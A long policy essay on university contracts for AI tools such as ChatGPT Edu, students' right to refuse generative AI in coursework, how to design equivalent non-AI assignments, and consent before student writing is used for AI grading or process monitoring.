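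Students got access in August, after a training module that now takes 30 minutes. The assembly's chair had finished the original staff version in about five minutes. Axios' *CU rolls out ChatGPT amid continuing concerns* (2026) reported that working groups of faculty, staff and students would give feedback before the campuses decided how many licences to fund next year. The critics got a longer training course and some student involvement, though only after the university had signed, as well as a new data section whose value is in dispute. They did not get named auditors, and CU Boulder still describes the people who may obtain chats in general terms, as "authorized university officials" and campus IT security staff.

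Colorado has until the end of 2026 to renew its OpenAI contract. The Boulder Faculty Assembly's *Synthesis of OpenAI Contract Comments* (2026), which summarizes faculty comments from April, mainly recommends not renewing. The University of California, a much larger system, will pay OpenAI $1.2 million a year from December, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). The two packages may differ, but if Colorado renews, it can cite that deal when asking for a lower price or better terms.

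### The terms to negotiate

The table gives model wording for eight terms. A university's lawyers would need to adapt it.

| Term | Weak wording | Stronger wording | How a failure might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | "We do not train our public models on your data" | "The company will not use chats, files or usage data to train, test or improve any model" | A later model repeats an invented fact that the university planted in a test chat |
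| De-identified data | "The company may use de-identified data to improve its services" | "These limits also cover data without names and anything derived from it" | The company publishes research or launches a product based on students' chats |
| Retention | "The company keeps data for as long as necessary" | "The company deletes chats after 180 days, or within 30 days if the student deletes them sooner" | An old chat turns up in an export or a lawsuit |
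| Who may read chats | "Authorised officials may have access where appropriate" | "Only the holders of two named posts, acting together, may retrieve chats, for a recorded legal or security reason" | The access log has an entry without a reason, or an instructor knows what a student asked |
| Audit | "The company will supply its latest security report" | "An auditor chosen by the university may check training, deletion and access every year" | The company refuses a visit, or the auditor sees only security paperwork |
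| Breach notice | "The company will give prompt notice of a confirmed breach" | "The company will give notice within 72 hours of suspecting a breach, including an accidental exposure" | Students read about it in the press first |
| Deletion when a student leaves | "The company deletes all data when the contract ends" | "A student who leaves has 60 days to export her chats. The company then deletes them within 30 days and confirms this in writing" | A graduate who re-enrols finds her old chats |
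| Penalties | "The parties will work in good faith to resolve any breach" | "The company pays a fixed sum for each student affected, and the university may cancel and get a refund" | The company breaks a term and it costs nothing |

The exact wording of these clauses matters. A promise not to train "public" models, as in CU's announcement, leaves open whether OpenAI could train one for internal use. California State's contract rules out training both OpenAI's models and anyone else's, but a violation would still be hard to detect. If the university plants a fact in a chat and a new model repeats it, that is strong evidence of a violation. If the model doesn't repeat it, the company may still have trained on the chat, so a university also needs the right to inspect.

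Colorado's announcement used "audit" to mean the university checking up on a student, whereas the signatories wanted a way to check up on the university and the company. California State's contract allows an independent audit of OpenAI's operations and makes OpenAI pay for further audits if it falls well short. But the clause applies only "to the extent required by applicable law", so the university may have less power to inspect than it appears to.

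Colorado can decide who may read chats with little help from OpenAI, even if the company refuses every other request. OpenAI's software already lets a workspace owner choose who can retrieve messages, so the university can name those people in its own policy and publish how often they retrieve messages.

The contract's definition of a breach should also cover accidental exposure. Otherwise, after an exposure like the one at Oxford, which came from a misunderstood sharing option, a company could say that nobody had broken in, so it had nothing to report.

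The AAUP's recommendations on penalties are nearly the reverse of what Brown described in Colorado. It wants the company to indemnify the university, prove it has insurance, and pay an amount proportional to the harm. A large AI company may refuse, especially if the university is a small customer. A refund and a right to cancel are more realistic, and cancelling would at least stop the harm from continuing.

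A contract can't remove every privacy risk. Colorado's faculty worried that people could obtain chats through the state's public records law, which OpenAI can't waive. Students are probably safer than staff here, because FERPA has no general exception for public records requests.

### Microsoft's agreement with the American Federation of Teachers

Colorado negotiated alone, but a large organisation can bargain for many institutions at once. In September 2026, Microsoft signed an agreement on AI in schools with the National Academy for AI Instruction. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with nearly 1.9 million members, set up the academy as a training body. The academy depends on $23 million in funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it is trying to bind.

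Under the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), Microsoft may not sell data from students or teachers, or use it for advertising or product development. Microsoft also may not train models on the data, even if it is de-identified. The one exception to the training ban is that Microsoft may use the minimum data necessary to detect safety and security risks, such as self-harm, threats of violence and cyberattacks, and to improve the software that detects them.

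The ban on product development still lets Microsoft use "telemetry", meaning de-identified technical data about how a product runs, to improve its products, though not to train generative models. A count of crashes would do students no harm, but a record of how often they reject a suggested sentence, which would also help improve the product, is much closer to data about how they write.

The agreement requires outside audits, mostly security certifications. These may not show whether a student's essay ended up in a training set. For that, the academy depends largely on a statement that a senior Microsoft officer must sign each year if the academy asks. The deletion terms are not especially strict either. Microsoft has up to 180 days to erase data after a customer starts deletion, while OpenAI normally takes 30 days on ChatGPT Edu. A university should therefore compare the agreement with the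 terms it already has before copying all of it.

A school that adds the terms to its own contract can cancel and seek damages if Microsoft fails to correct a serious breach. Microsoft can leave the overall agreement with 60 days' notice, but the bans on training and sale continue indefinitely.

#### Whether it covers universities

The agreement defines a customer as any "educational entity located in the United States" that licenses the products, which includes universities. It requires Microsoft to offer the protections to all such customers on request within 90 days of signing, or by 6 December 2026. But the formal request process is for school districts, and Microsoft and the union have talked publicly about schools. A university has a good argument that it qualifies and should put the request in writing.

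The university should also ask which products the agreement covers. It applies to AI tools designed mainly for education and excludes general office products, even when schools use them. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which SURF assessed for Dutch universities, is sold for general office use and may well be excluded. If so, the agreement wouldn't protect a student who uses Copilot to revise an essay in Word.

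Only Microsoft had signed by mid-September. ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing similar terms with the union, while Google had not said whether it would offer them. Universities can ask any of these companies for the same terms when they buy or renew, without waiting for a union agreement.

### Giving students a say in purchases

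The AAUP proposes that faculty, staff and students each elect members to a committee that oversees educational technology. The committee would take part in every stage of a purchase, press for an assessment before the university decides, and have money to keep checking where the data goes. It would also need real power, such as an agreement that the university will cancel any contract the committee finds "harmful or unhelpful".

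How committee members are chosen can affect how well they represent students. California State says that an advisory committee that included students unanimously backed renewing its OpenAI contract. Yet Hyson (2026), in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*, reported in October that students at San Diego State were protesting against the contract. Elections would let students vote out members who didn't speak for them, though they wouldn't end such disagreements.

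A power to cancel at any time could hurt students who rely on a tool for their coursework, and "unhelpful" is a vague reason to end a contract. A committee vote before the university signs and at each renewal would be safer. This would suit Colorado's contract well because it comes up for renewal every year. Student members would still need training and access to a lawyer, since even Colorado's faculty disagreed about what the amended contract meant.

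A majority vote can't consent on behalf of a student who objects. In a brief in a Stanford student journal, Langevine asks the US Department of Education to forbid using student data for non-educational purposes unless the student has opted in. The rule would cover de-identified data and derived data such as engagement scores. Universities that receive federal money would also have to commission independent audits, every two years for large ones and every three for small ones.

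Consent works much better for OpenAI's study of student chats than for a compulsory tool, because a student can refuse and still get comments on her essay and the same grade. An opt-in rule would also fix a weakness in California State's contract, which lets OpenAI use chats to improve its services if the university agrees, without giving students a say.

The proposal has gaps. A company could call almost any improvement to a writing tool educational, so the rule should cover everything beyond the student's own course. The company would also have to ask a student before de-identifying her data, because afterward it may be unable to find that data if she changes her mind. For most universities, a complete ban on secondary use is simpler, and it protects students who would click "yes" without reading. Opt-in makes more sense when a university has a specific project that some students might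 want to support.

### When good terms help to justify a requirement

Josh Golin, who runs the online safety group Fairplay, told the Associated Press that he found the safety provisions in Microsoft's agreement meaningful. But he worried that schools would conclude from good privacy terms that they "should be using the tool". University instructors could make the same mistake. One who had avoided assigning ChatGPT because of privacy concerns might add it to the syllabus after reading that the university has a secure contract.

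In comments on the contract, some Boulder faculty similarly called it a de facto endorsement of AI that their own course policies couldn't overcome. Brown told Axios that students and faculty had not had "any sense of consent" about the decision. Better privacy terms could plausibly lead more instructors to require a tool, since the contract removes one of the best reasons not to, but nobody seems to have measured this.

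Strong privacy terms don't give students a choice about using a required tool, but that doesn't mean a university should settle for weaker ones. A student who must submit an essay about her family is better off if the company can't train on it, and so is a classmate who uses the tool willingly.

When a university approves a contract for an AI writing tool, it can state that the approval covers only data protection and does not authorise anyone to require the tool, which is a separate decision. It should also avoid judging the contract by how many people use the tool, because administrators who need high numbers to justify renewal have a reason to promote it.

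Stevens wrote that Colorado's agreement does not require students to use AI, but she left decisions about assignments to faculty. CU Boulder states in its FAQ, in an answer about AI's environmental impact, that individual use "remains optional". A student whose syllabus requires ChatGPT could quote that line to her instructor, but the FAQ doesn't explain who would settle the disagreement or how she could do the assignment without ChatGPT.

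## Offering an alternative to students who refuse

Colorado's assurance that AI use "remains optional" helps students only if they can complete the assignment another way. The Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), the American body of college writing teachers, went further on 6 March 2026, when its members passed a resolution affirming the right of students and teachers in writing courses to "refuse to sign up for, prompt, or otherwise use generative AI".

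### The claim that students have a right to refuse

CCCC's *2026 Resolutions* (2026) bases the right to refuse mainly on academic freedom. CCCC argues that instructors should choose their technologies just as they choose their course materials, and that students who are learning to think critically should have a say in the tools they learn with. It also cites its 1974 resolution on students' right to their own language, because AI models can push everyone towards the same standard English. It raises further concerns about exploited workers, the environment and companies that profit from student writing, and asks instructors not to attribute a refusal to laziness or ignorance.

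For the practical side, CCCC borrowed four duties for instructors from Palumbo's *A Student’s Right to Refuse Generative AI* (2025), an essay by a Syracuse University student:

- Get a student's consent before putting her work into a generative AI tool.
- Tell students about any use of AI in grading, course design or other teaching.
- If the class uses AI, explain why, and how it will help students meet the learning outcomes.
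- Respect a student's refusal, ideally by offering assignments without AI that don't cut her off from class discussions and activities.

The duty to respect a refusal is the one students in compulsory courses need most, but it is also the most hedged. CCCC calls assignments without AI only "ideal", so an instructor could affirm the right to refuse and still offer no alternative assignment.

The resolution doesn't bind any university, and the organisation that passed it is closing. Its parent, the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), dissolved CCCC in July 2026, citing finances, declining participation and governance problems. NCTE did not mention AI. In October the team handling the closure was still deciding whether CCCC's resolutions would stay on NCTE's website, move to another organisation or go into an archive (CCCC, 2026). A university that agrees with the resolution should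 therefore write the rule into its own policy rather than rely on a link to the original.

#### The McGill student who refused Turnitin

Students were refusing compulsory software long before ChatGPT. In autumn 2003 Jesse Rosenfeld, a second-year student at McGill University in Montreal, refused to submit his economics assignments through Turnitin and handed in paper copies. CAUT's *McGill student penalized for not using internet plagiarism service* reported that he received a zero. He objected that a private company would profit from his essay and that the check treated him as guilty until proven innocent.

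Keller (2004) reported in *Anti-plagiarism service sparks fight* that Rosenfeld appealed as far as an associate dean, who offered a compromise in which the university would mark his other assignments if he wrote a ten-page paper on research methods. He declined, and in January 2004 a committee of McGill's senate ruled that those assignments would be marked anyway. The compromise was a poor one, because the extra paper would have been a penalty for refusing.

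McGill spent the rest of that year writing a general rule. *Senate report* (McGill Reporter, 2004) describes how the senate sent back a draft in March while several dozen students protested with placards. The final policy, reprinted in *Proposal to Repeal the Policy on Text-Matching Software* (Buddle, 2018), required instructors to offer at least two alternatives that were "not unduly onerous", such as handing in several drafts, an annotated bibliography or a short oral examination. Students could not lose marks for choosing an alternative, and instructors had to announce all this in writing before the deadline for dropping the course.

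By 2018 McGill no longer had a licence for such software, and Buddle, the dean of students, proposed repealing the policy. But a McGill official told the senate that the policy had begun with concerns about student data privacy, according to The Tribune, a campus newspaper. Most of the policy would work for chatbots with little change. However, its alternatives only had to show that a student had written her own essay, whereas an alternative to a chatbot has to teach her something.

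#### Conrad's bill of rights

The first well-known proposal about AI itself was Kathryn Conrad's *A Blueprint For An AI Bill of Rights For Education* (2023), which adapted a White House document on AI rights. It proposed that students be able to opt out of assignments that may expose their creative work to "data surveillance and use without compensation", and to ask, without fear of reprisal, why an assignment requires a particular system. Instructors would decide whether to use AI, as long as they respected these rights.

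Conrad's opt-out depends on a risk to the student's work. If a university's contract ruled out training and kept the chats private, an instructor could argue that the risk was gone and the opt-out no longer applied. The CCCC right would apply whatever the contract said, so it also protects a student who wants to write her own sentences or who objects to the industry on principle. Later proposals include a Student AI Bill of Rights, which *Students need more than AI access* (eCampus News, April 2026) welcomed.

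### Objections to a right to refuse

Three weeks after the vote, the blog post *The Trouble with Refusal Rights* (2026) argued that CCCC had chosen the wrong concept. A right is either a legal protection or a moral claim about what people are owed, and the post contends that the resolution establishes neither. Universities routinely tell students which course website, plagiarism checker and specialist software to use, and nobody calls that a violation of rights. If a chatbot harms students' writing, the post argues, instructors should present evidence of the harm and keep the chatbot out of their courses. Declaring a right ends that argument too early, because people can only respect a right or violate it.

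A right against mental interference might provide a deeper moral basis for offering an alternative, but extending it to chatbots would take a further argument. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* gives the example of a person who secretly applies a small electric current to a gloomy housemate's brain to cheer him up. The paper argues that such a right fully explains why this is wrong and that other explanations don't. Its argument is about influence by purely physical means, whereas a chatbot influences a student through words she reads, as a textbook does.

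The blogger is probably correct that "right" is a stronger word than the problem needs. A university can drop the word and lose very little, because McGill's rule protected students by telling instructors exactly what to offer. Dropping it also addresses another of the blogger's complaints, that an individual right overrides the faculty's collective authority over the curriculum, since a department can adopt an opt-out collectively, like any other rule about its courses.

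The blogger also asks who is forcing anyone, and reports finding no American college that requires writing instructors to teach with generative AI. *AI is an Academic Freedom Issue* reads the same AAUP survey differently, arguing that if 15% of the academics who responded say their institution mandates AI use, that is 15% too many. Both arguments concern what teachers are required to do. Students do face requirements, since 45% of the instructors in the Elon University survey said they set assignments that specifically call for generative AI.

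The blogger argues that if AI is central to a course, letting students opt out means running two parallel courses, and that if it isn't central, "the point is moot". The second claim is wrong, because an instructor can require a tool that the course could easily do without, as with the student who had the family essay. Offering an alternative to one exercise is also much less than running a second course, since the lectures, readings, deadlines and most of the grading stay the same.

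It is harder to say where refusal should stop. The blogger argues that instructors who reject ChatGPT because of its data centres should also give up Zoom and university email, and the same argument could apply to students. But a student who refuses the chatbot misses one exercise, whereas she could hardly take the course without email or the course website.

#### Large classes and insecure jobs

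A writing teacher who builds AI into assignments raises more practical objections in *Another CCCC, Another Rejection of AI* (2026). One assignment, a podcast, requires the voice software ElevenLabs. The teacher could offer an alternative because the classes are small, but doubts this would be possible in a course with many dozens of students. Students also don't find out how a course uses AI until they see the syllabus. The teacher suggests that registrars flag courses that use AI so students can choose accordingly.

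There is some evidence that large courses can let students choose not to use AI in their work. *To Use or to Refuse?* (2025) describes a 13-week design course in Singapore with more than 500 first-year students. Students had to reflect on whether they had used AI as a tool, as a teammate or not at all, and the course treated deliberate non-use as a legitimate choice. But everyone still learned AI-based design methods, and the course ran an AI competition, so this is not evidence that a large course can replace a compulsory AI exercise.

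Flagging sections that require AI in the timetable is a good idea and takes little effort. Every syllabus at the University of British Columbia must explain from 1 September 2026 whether students may use generative AI in work they submit, according to UBC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Syllabus Language*. But students often read the syllabus only after they have registered, and a timetable flag would reach them earlier. The flag wouldn't help much if every section of a compulsory course required AI, or if the only section without it clashed with a student's job, so the university would also have to keep some sections free of required AI.

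The same teacher also criticizes the tenured professors who drafted the resolution for ignoring instructors' job insecurity. Many writing instructors work on short contracts and can't easily say no when the university puts AI literacy into the curriculum. They have no good way to solve this problem within their own classrooms. An instructor who fears for her job may also hesitate to offer students an opt-out that her department dislikes. A university-wide rule would help, because she could point to it instead of defending a personal decision.

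### Three policies and a pilot

The Emory Writing Program's *Basic Generative AI Use Policy Statement* bans students from using generative AI for coursework unless an instructor makes its output an object of analysis or critical reflection, or ties its use to a stated learning outcome or assignment. Even then, a student can refuse without penalty. The policy cites the CCCC resolution, so the resolution has already become a rule at one university.

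This policy strongly protects students who object to AI, and it is easy to provide where few assignments use AI. It is much less generous to students who want to use AI. It prohibits using AI to correct grammar or translate a draft into English, and it covers Grammarly. Unless the university makes a separate accommodation, students who have dyslexia or are still learning English lose some freedom in order to protect the freedom of those who object.

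The University of Missouri System's *Required Use of Generative AI* allows instructors to require AI when its use is directly tied to the learning objectives. It says they should choose tools the university has licensed, offer alternatives without AI to students with ethical objections, and consider individual accommodations. The guidance doesn't explain what the alternative should be when using AI is itself the objective. It also mentions only moral and ethical reasons for opting out, so a student who wants to learn to revise by herself might not qualify. Case-by-case decisions also require her to explain her reasons to the person who grades her.

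East Tennessee State University's *Student Resistance to Using AI* takes a stricter approach. It advises instructors to discuss objections in good faith, but to treat the tool like an assigned textbook if AI literacy is a goal of the course or the instructor believes AI is essential to the assignment. A student may still object, but she will lose marks if she doesn't use it. Where AI is only helpful, the instructor should offer routes with and without it from the start. Relying on the instructor's belief is a weakness, because an instructor who has built an assignment around a chatbot will usually think it essential.

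At Colorado State University, Andrew Meyer presented a method that he calls "Constitution, Choice, Ledger" in *Making Refusal a Real Option*. The class drafts and ratifies a binding AI policy, each student chooses either to collaborate with AI or to refuse it entirely, and everyone documents their thinking throughout. Meyer tried the method in two interdisciplinary seminars in spring 2026. Well over half of the students refused AI, and Meyer judged their work no less rigorous.

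We can learn very little from two seminars about how many students would refuse elsewhere. Suppose 25 of 40 students refused. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to more than three quarters. The real uncertainty is larger, because students who debate a policy together influence one another. All the students had also discussed AI with a teacher who presented refusal as a serious option, and Meyer both designed the method and judged the results. Still, the pilot suggests that instructors shouldn't assume few students will refuse when refusing doesn't disadvantage them.

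### How to design an alternative

The instructor writes down the learning goal as what students should be able to do afterwards, without mentioning the tool. For example, the goal behind the instruction "Use ChatGPT to improve your essay" might be "Judge comments on a draft and decide which to follow."

In *When students conscientiously object to using AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026), Guy Curtis of the University of Western Australia recommends that before making AI compulsory in an assessment, instructors ask whether using it is a learning outcome or only a means to one. A simple check is whether the instructor could have set the exercise in 2021. Learning to judge comments on drafts doesn't require a chatbot, since people did this long before chatbots existed, but learning to write instructions that get reliable answers from a language model does require one.

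**Choose an alternative.** There are four main kinds, and each suits different objections.

| Alternative | What the student does | What it solves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied transcripts | Analyses a chatbot conversation the instructor has prepared | She needs no account, and her own writing stays out of the tool | She doesn't practise prompting, and someone still used the chatbot |
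| Instructor's account | Writes prompts, which the instructor enters before sending her the replies | The company doesn't get her login or contact details | The company still gets her text, and the instructor sees her questions |
| Locally run model | Uses a model on her own or the university's computer | Her text doesn't have to go to an AI company | The model may be weaker, and it doesn't satisfy an objection to AI itself |
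| Work without AI | Gets comments from a tutor or classmate, or revises with a checklist | It meets objections about privacy, authorship and principle | She doesn't practise judging a machine's comments |

If the student with the family essay worries only about OpenAI, a local model may be enough. If she wants to learn to start from a blank page, she needs to draft without any model, though she might be willing to analyse a transcript later. Getting comments from a classmate would keep her essay away from the company, but she may prefer to have a stranger in a data centre read about her family than a classmate. It is therefore worth offering two alternatives, as McGill did.

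College of Western Idaho's *What If I Don't Use Generative AI?* tells students that some instructors give sample chatbot conversations to those who opt out, and advises them to ask early. An instructor who does this should base the sample conversations on an invented essay rather than a previous student's. If she uses her own account for these students, she should not give them the password, because students who shared the login could read one another's chats.

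The AI assignment and its alternative should take the same amount of work. They should have the same deadline, the same number of marks and, as nearly as possible, the same grading criteria. The instructor or an assistant should then complete both and time them. UBC's rule that students who refuse must not risk lower grades or a worse learning experience is the right standard, and timing both versions helps reveal an unequal workload, the most common way of failing it.

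**Students should be able to choose privately.** East Tennessee's advice to publish every route along with the assignment is sound because nobody has to ask for an exception. Students can pick a route on a form that classmates can't see, without giving a reason, and change their minds until a stated date. The College of Western Idaho chapter includes a statement for students who avoid AI, with a blank after "I chose not to use AI because". The answers would interest some instructors, but a student whose reason is private should be able to leave it blank.

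### A class of 120 in which 12 refuse

In the model notice's revision exercise, students paste a draft into ChatGPT Edu, get ten comments and decide which to ignore. In a class of 120, 12 students choose the alternative, which is to do the same with ten chatbot comments on an invented essay. A teaching assistant who doesn't grade them also comments briefly on their own drafts, so they still get advice on their writing. The figures in this example are illustrative.

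| Step for the student | With ChatGPT Edu | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Read the privacy notice and log in | 15 minutes | None |
| Get comments on her own draft | 20 minutes | None |
| Read the supplied essay and comments | None | 25 minutes |
| Judge ten comments and give reasons | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Read the assistant's comments on her draft | None | 10 minutes |
| Revise her draft | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
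| Total | 2 hours 35 minutes | 2 hours 35 minutes |

The assistant who supplies comments should not also be the grader, because students will hesitate to ignore comments from someone who marks them. The freedom to ignore comments is one advantage of a chatbot, and a separate grader preserves it for students who refuse to use one.

| Extra work for staff | First term | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Write the invented essay and prepare the comments | 3 hours | None |
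| Do both versions and adjust the length | 2.5 hours | None |
| Set up the form and answer questions | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Adapt the grading criteria | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Comment on 12 drafts at 15 minutes each | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Total | 10 hours | 4.5 hours |

At ten minutes an essay, grading the whole class takes 20 hours whichever option students choose. Offering the alternative adds 50% to that time in the first term and less than 25% in later terms. An instructor paid by the course shouldn't have to do this extra work unpaid, so the department should pay for the assistant's time.

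Most of the work in the first term doesn't depend on class size. With 30 students and three refusals it would still take 7.75 hours, or more than two and a half hours for each student who refused, compared with 50 minutes each in the class of 120. Contrary to the objection about large classes, the work per refusal is lower in a large class than in a small one, at least when the instructor can prepare the alternative once.

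The number of refusals matters more. If 60% of the class refused, in line with Meyer's seminars, the assistant would have 72 drafts to read and the first term would take 25 extra hours. At that point, it would take less staff time to have students comment on one another's drafts, if they are willing to share them. An instructor whose students mostly refuse might also reconsider whether the exercise should use a chatbot by default.

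### How an alternative can fail

| Failure | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing means extra work | Students report more hours, or switch to the chatbot close to the deadline | Time both versions again and cut the longer one |
| A group task exposes the refuser | Groupmates ask why she won't log in, or do the AI part without her | Give every group some work on a supplied transcript, so that her part is a normal one |
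| The alternative teaches less | Her later essays lack a skill that her classmates have | Go back to the learning goal and rebuild the exercise |
| The course assumes AI use later on | An exam question asks about "your conversation with ChatGPT" | Check every later task before term starts |
| The alternative is the easy option | Students with no objection choose it to save time | Make it as demanding as the other route |
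| Nobody opts out | The form stays empty all term | Ask the class anonymously why |

Comparing average marks won't show much when only 12 students take the alternative, because two weak essays could produce a gap. Reading both groups' work side by side is more useful.

An opt-out that nobody uses can easily be mistaken for a success. Perhaps nobody objects, but students may not have noticed the option, or may fear that the instructor will think less of them for taking it. The instructor can check by asking students anonymously in the first week whether they would rather not use the chatbot. If about 12 of the 120 say yes and none picks the alternative, the option probably isn't working. East Tennessee also warns that some students resist silently, and suggests watching their body language or asking them directly. Asking in front of the class would expose those students.

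### When AI is the subject of the course

A student who takes a course on AI can't expect to avoid the subject, but she may not need to use every AI product. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes a course at the University of Washington Bothell that didn't mention AI tools in its 2023 syllabus but required them in spring 2026. The course had no exams, and its 46 students could have AI write their code but had to write their reflections in their own voice.

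Two of Pisan's assignments show why it helps to consider each task separately. In one, students decoded a message in Morse code by instructing a chatbot to write the program, and could not write any code themselves. The goal was to learn to direct an AI model, so a transcript of someone else doing it would be a poor substitute. In the other, students played *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game about a machine that pursues a single goal too well, and wrote about what it showed. That assignment teaches a good deal about AI without requiring a chatbot.

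When the learning goal requires a language model, instructors can still let students choose which model and whose account they use, and what they type. A student who objects to OpenAI could solve the Morse puzzle, which contains nothing personal, with a local model. If a student objects to all language models, her goals conflict with the course, and the instructor should tell her early enough for her to leave.

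Pisan's students also discussed who should control AI in teaching, and in groups they endorsed a "Student Bill of AI Rights." It required their instructor to disclose any use of AI, let students appeal an AI grade to a human, and personally solve any AI-generated problem before assigning it. Pisan reports that Google's Gemini generated the exercise and offered the same three rights as examples. None of them lets a student refuse to use AI. In another exercise, the groups considered an imaginary student who refuses AI and therefore spends more time on her work and gets lower grades. They found her principled but uncompetitive. The exercise included the penalty in its description of her, so their verdict is little evidence about a student who has an equivalent alternative.

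Pisan had planned for students to build a language model from scratch, on the principle that people should understand a tool they have to use, but the class ran out of time. The exercise would have suited many objectors, because they could have learned how the technology works without giving a company their essays.

Learning about AI and using it are easier to separate in a general requirement than in a computer science course. Armesto (2026), in *‘Question of our time’*, reported in November that more colleges in Georgia were adding AI to their compulsory curriculum, including in a class for first-year students at Agnes Scott College. Students can't drop a class like that, so the college should let them pass it by studying how AI works, what it gets wrong and whom it affects, without opening an account with an AI tool.

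### When the AI can't be switched off

Default AI features are harder to refuse because they come with software that students need for other reasons. Packback, which sells a platform for class discussions and writing, has published its response to a student who objected to using AI. The student had emailed an instructor to say that AI was morally wrong and that its data centres harmed the environment and nearby communities. The student asked whether Packback's AI could be switched off or whether the work could be submitted another way.

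Packback's *A Student Told Me They Were Ethically Opposed to AI* takes the student's environmental concern seriously but argues that most of it doesn't apply to Packback. According to the company, its instant feedback, scoring and moderation mainly use fixed rules and predictive models, which are closer to a spam filter than to ChatGPT and need far less energy. The company calculates that a year of its hosting emits less carbon dioxide than the passengers on one return flight between Denver and Chicago. Packback labels the few features that use generative AI, and the instructor had made them optional, so the student could get full marks without them.

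The distinction may satisfy a student who objects only to generative AI. Packback also sensibly advises instructors to check how the assignment is set up before replying, and to warn students before any task that needs a generative feature. It adds that optional use was this instructor's choice, not the platform's default.

But Packback has a product to sell, and its reply doesn't settle what the student asked. Even if she skips the optional generative features, the predictive ones still run, and Packback doesn't explain whether an instructor can turn those off or accept the work another way. It's also unclear whether the carbon figure for hosting includes generative models that other companies may run for Packback. A student who thinks AI is morally wrong may not care how little electricity it uses. She might object even more to a machine that scores her writing than to one that offers to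 help with it.

An instructor who gets an email like this should first ask the administrator which features the university can disable, and for whom. If a writing feature has to stay on, the student can draft in a plain text editor and paste in the finished essay, so that she sees no suggestions while deciding what to say. This doesn't prevent software from processing the essay afterwards. If the platform is only used to hand in work, the instructor can accept a printed copy, which is all Rosenfeld wanted in 2003.

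A discussion platform is harder to replace because the rest of the class is on it. A student who avoids it by emailing her comments to the instructor misses the conversation. The instructor could hold some discussions in class and count them equally, or move them all to a plain message board. If neither is possible, the university should ask the company for a way to turn off the AI before it renews the contract.

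## Asking separately before student writing is used for grading, monitoring or research

The student with the family essay might choose ChatGPT even if her instructor offers a fair alternative, because she wants its comments on her draft. Consent has to be specific to be valid, so hers covers only the comments. Her instructor may also want to mark the finished essay with a model, check how she wrote it, or give it to a colleague for research. Each use puts her writing in front of different people for a different purpose. She might be glad to help a researcher but not want anyone to watch her delete a sentence about her father.

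### Grading with a model

A student who uses a chatbot decides what to paste into it, but if her instructor uses one to grade her work, the instructor makes that decision and she may never find out.

University rules on using AI for grading and feedback vary widely. The University of Hartford tells staff not to use AI to grade assignments or give feedback. Yeshiva University's *Undergraduate Artificial Intelligence in Teaching and Learning Policy* (2026) lets instructors draft feedback with approved tools, as long as they review and confirm the grades themselves. Under the policy, instructors should disclose substantial AI-generated feedback but don't have to ask students first. Aspen University's *Faculty Handbook* also requires a person to make the final judgement.

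Students at the University of Melbourne have more say. Under the university's *Using AI for student assessment and feedback*, staff who want to use generative AI for these purposes should get their associate dean's endorsement, use only the university's secure tools and tell students how to opt out. They can attach a standard consent form to the assignment in Canvas. But the guidelines exempt tools already in the university's software package, such as Gradescope, so whether students can opt out may depend on which software their instructor uses.

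The most detailed rules are in the University of Utah's *Guidelines for Responsible Use of AI in Grading*. Even when using ChatGPT Edu, instructors must first remove names, student numbers and anything else that could identify the writer, including unusual life circumstances. Removing those details would leave very little of the bakery fire essay to comment on. The university's *AI-Assisted Grading Syllabus Statement* sensibly says the instructor should read such work directly. Students can also request grading without AI and don't have to give a reason, but the instructor only has to agree when it is feasible.

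Utah has instructors compare AI and human grading on a sample before they start, with good reason. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reported that researchers found language models too unreliable to measure student performance. If an instructor gives higher marks because of generous AI suggestions, a student who asked for human grading could get a lower mark than her classmates for equally good work. Using the model only for comments avoids this problem.

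The University of British Columbia's *Teaching with GenAI* tells instructors to get a student's permission only if the tool has not passed a privacy review and been approved for that use. Schneider (2026), in *AI-assisted Grading and Feedback*, argues that approval is not enough without the student's permission. Students in Canada normally own the copyright in their assignments, and removing a name doesn't give an instructor permission to copy the text into a model. The argument may be weaker in the United States, where a court let Turnitin's owner archive whole essays against the pupils' wishes.

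Schneider's advice works in either country. Like Palumbo, the Syracuse student whose proposals CCCC adopted, Schneider wants instructors to ask students before uploading their work, and adds that they should upload as little as possible. An instructor who wants clearer comments can have the model polish her notes without giving it the essay.

#### The complaint at Northeastern University

The best-known complaint about an instructor's use of ChatGPT was about lecture notes, not grading. Fortune (2025) reported that Ella Stapleton, a senior at Northeastern University, became suspicious of her business professor's notes when she found a stray ChatGPT citation in them. According to The Boston Globe's *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren’t happy about it*, she filed a formal complaint about his undisclosed use of AI and other issues with his teaching. She also asked for her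 tuition for the course back, more than $8,000, but Northeastern refused.

The professor, Rick Arrowood, replied that the notes were online resources he had not used in class. The Huntington News' *Northeastern AI policies under spotlight after viral New York Times article* reports that the university's policy at the time required anyone using AI in their work to check it regularly for accuracy and appropriateness.

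None of these reports suggests that Arrowood put Stapleton's writing into ChatGPT. Stapleton complained about honesty and value for money, not about her privacy or consent. Yeshiva's policy would have covered her complaint, since it also expects instructors to disclose substantial AI generation in course materials. A student whose instructor had uploaded her essay without asking would have a different and probably stronger complaint.

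### Writing inside software that records the process

Some instructors want to see how a student wrote her essay as well as the essay itself. Turnitin Clarity is an online editor that records the writing and gives the instructor a report. Grammarly Authorship makes a similar record in Google Docs, Microsoft Word or Grammarly's own editor, but gives the report to the student. The table shows what happens to an essay in each product, based on Turnitin's guides for students and instructors and Grammarly's *About Authorship*.

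| Stage | Turnitin Clarity | Grammarly Authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | The student accepts a licence agreement and writes online in Turnitin's editor | She turns tracking on in Google Docs or Word, but it starts automatically in Grammarly's editor |
| Typing | Insertions, deletions and revisions, with regular snapshots of the document | Everything she types, including text she later deletes |
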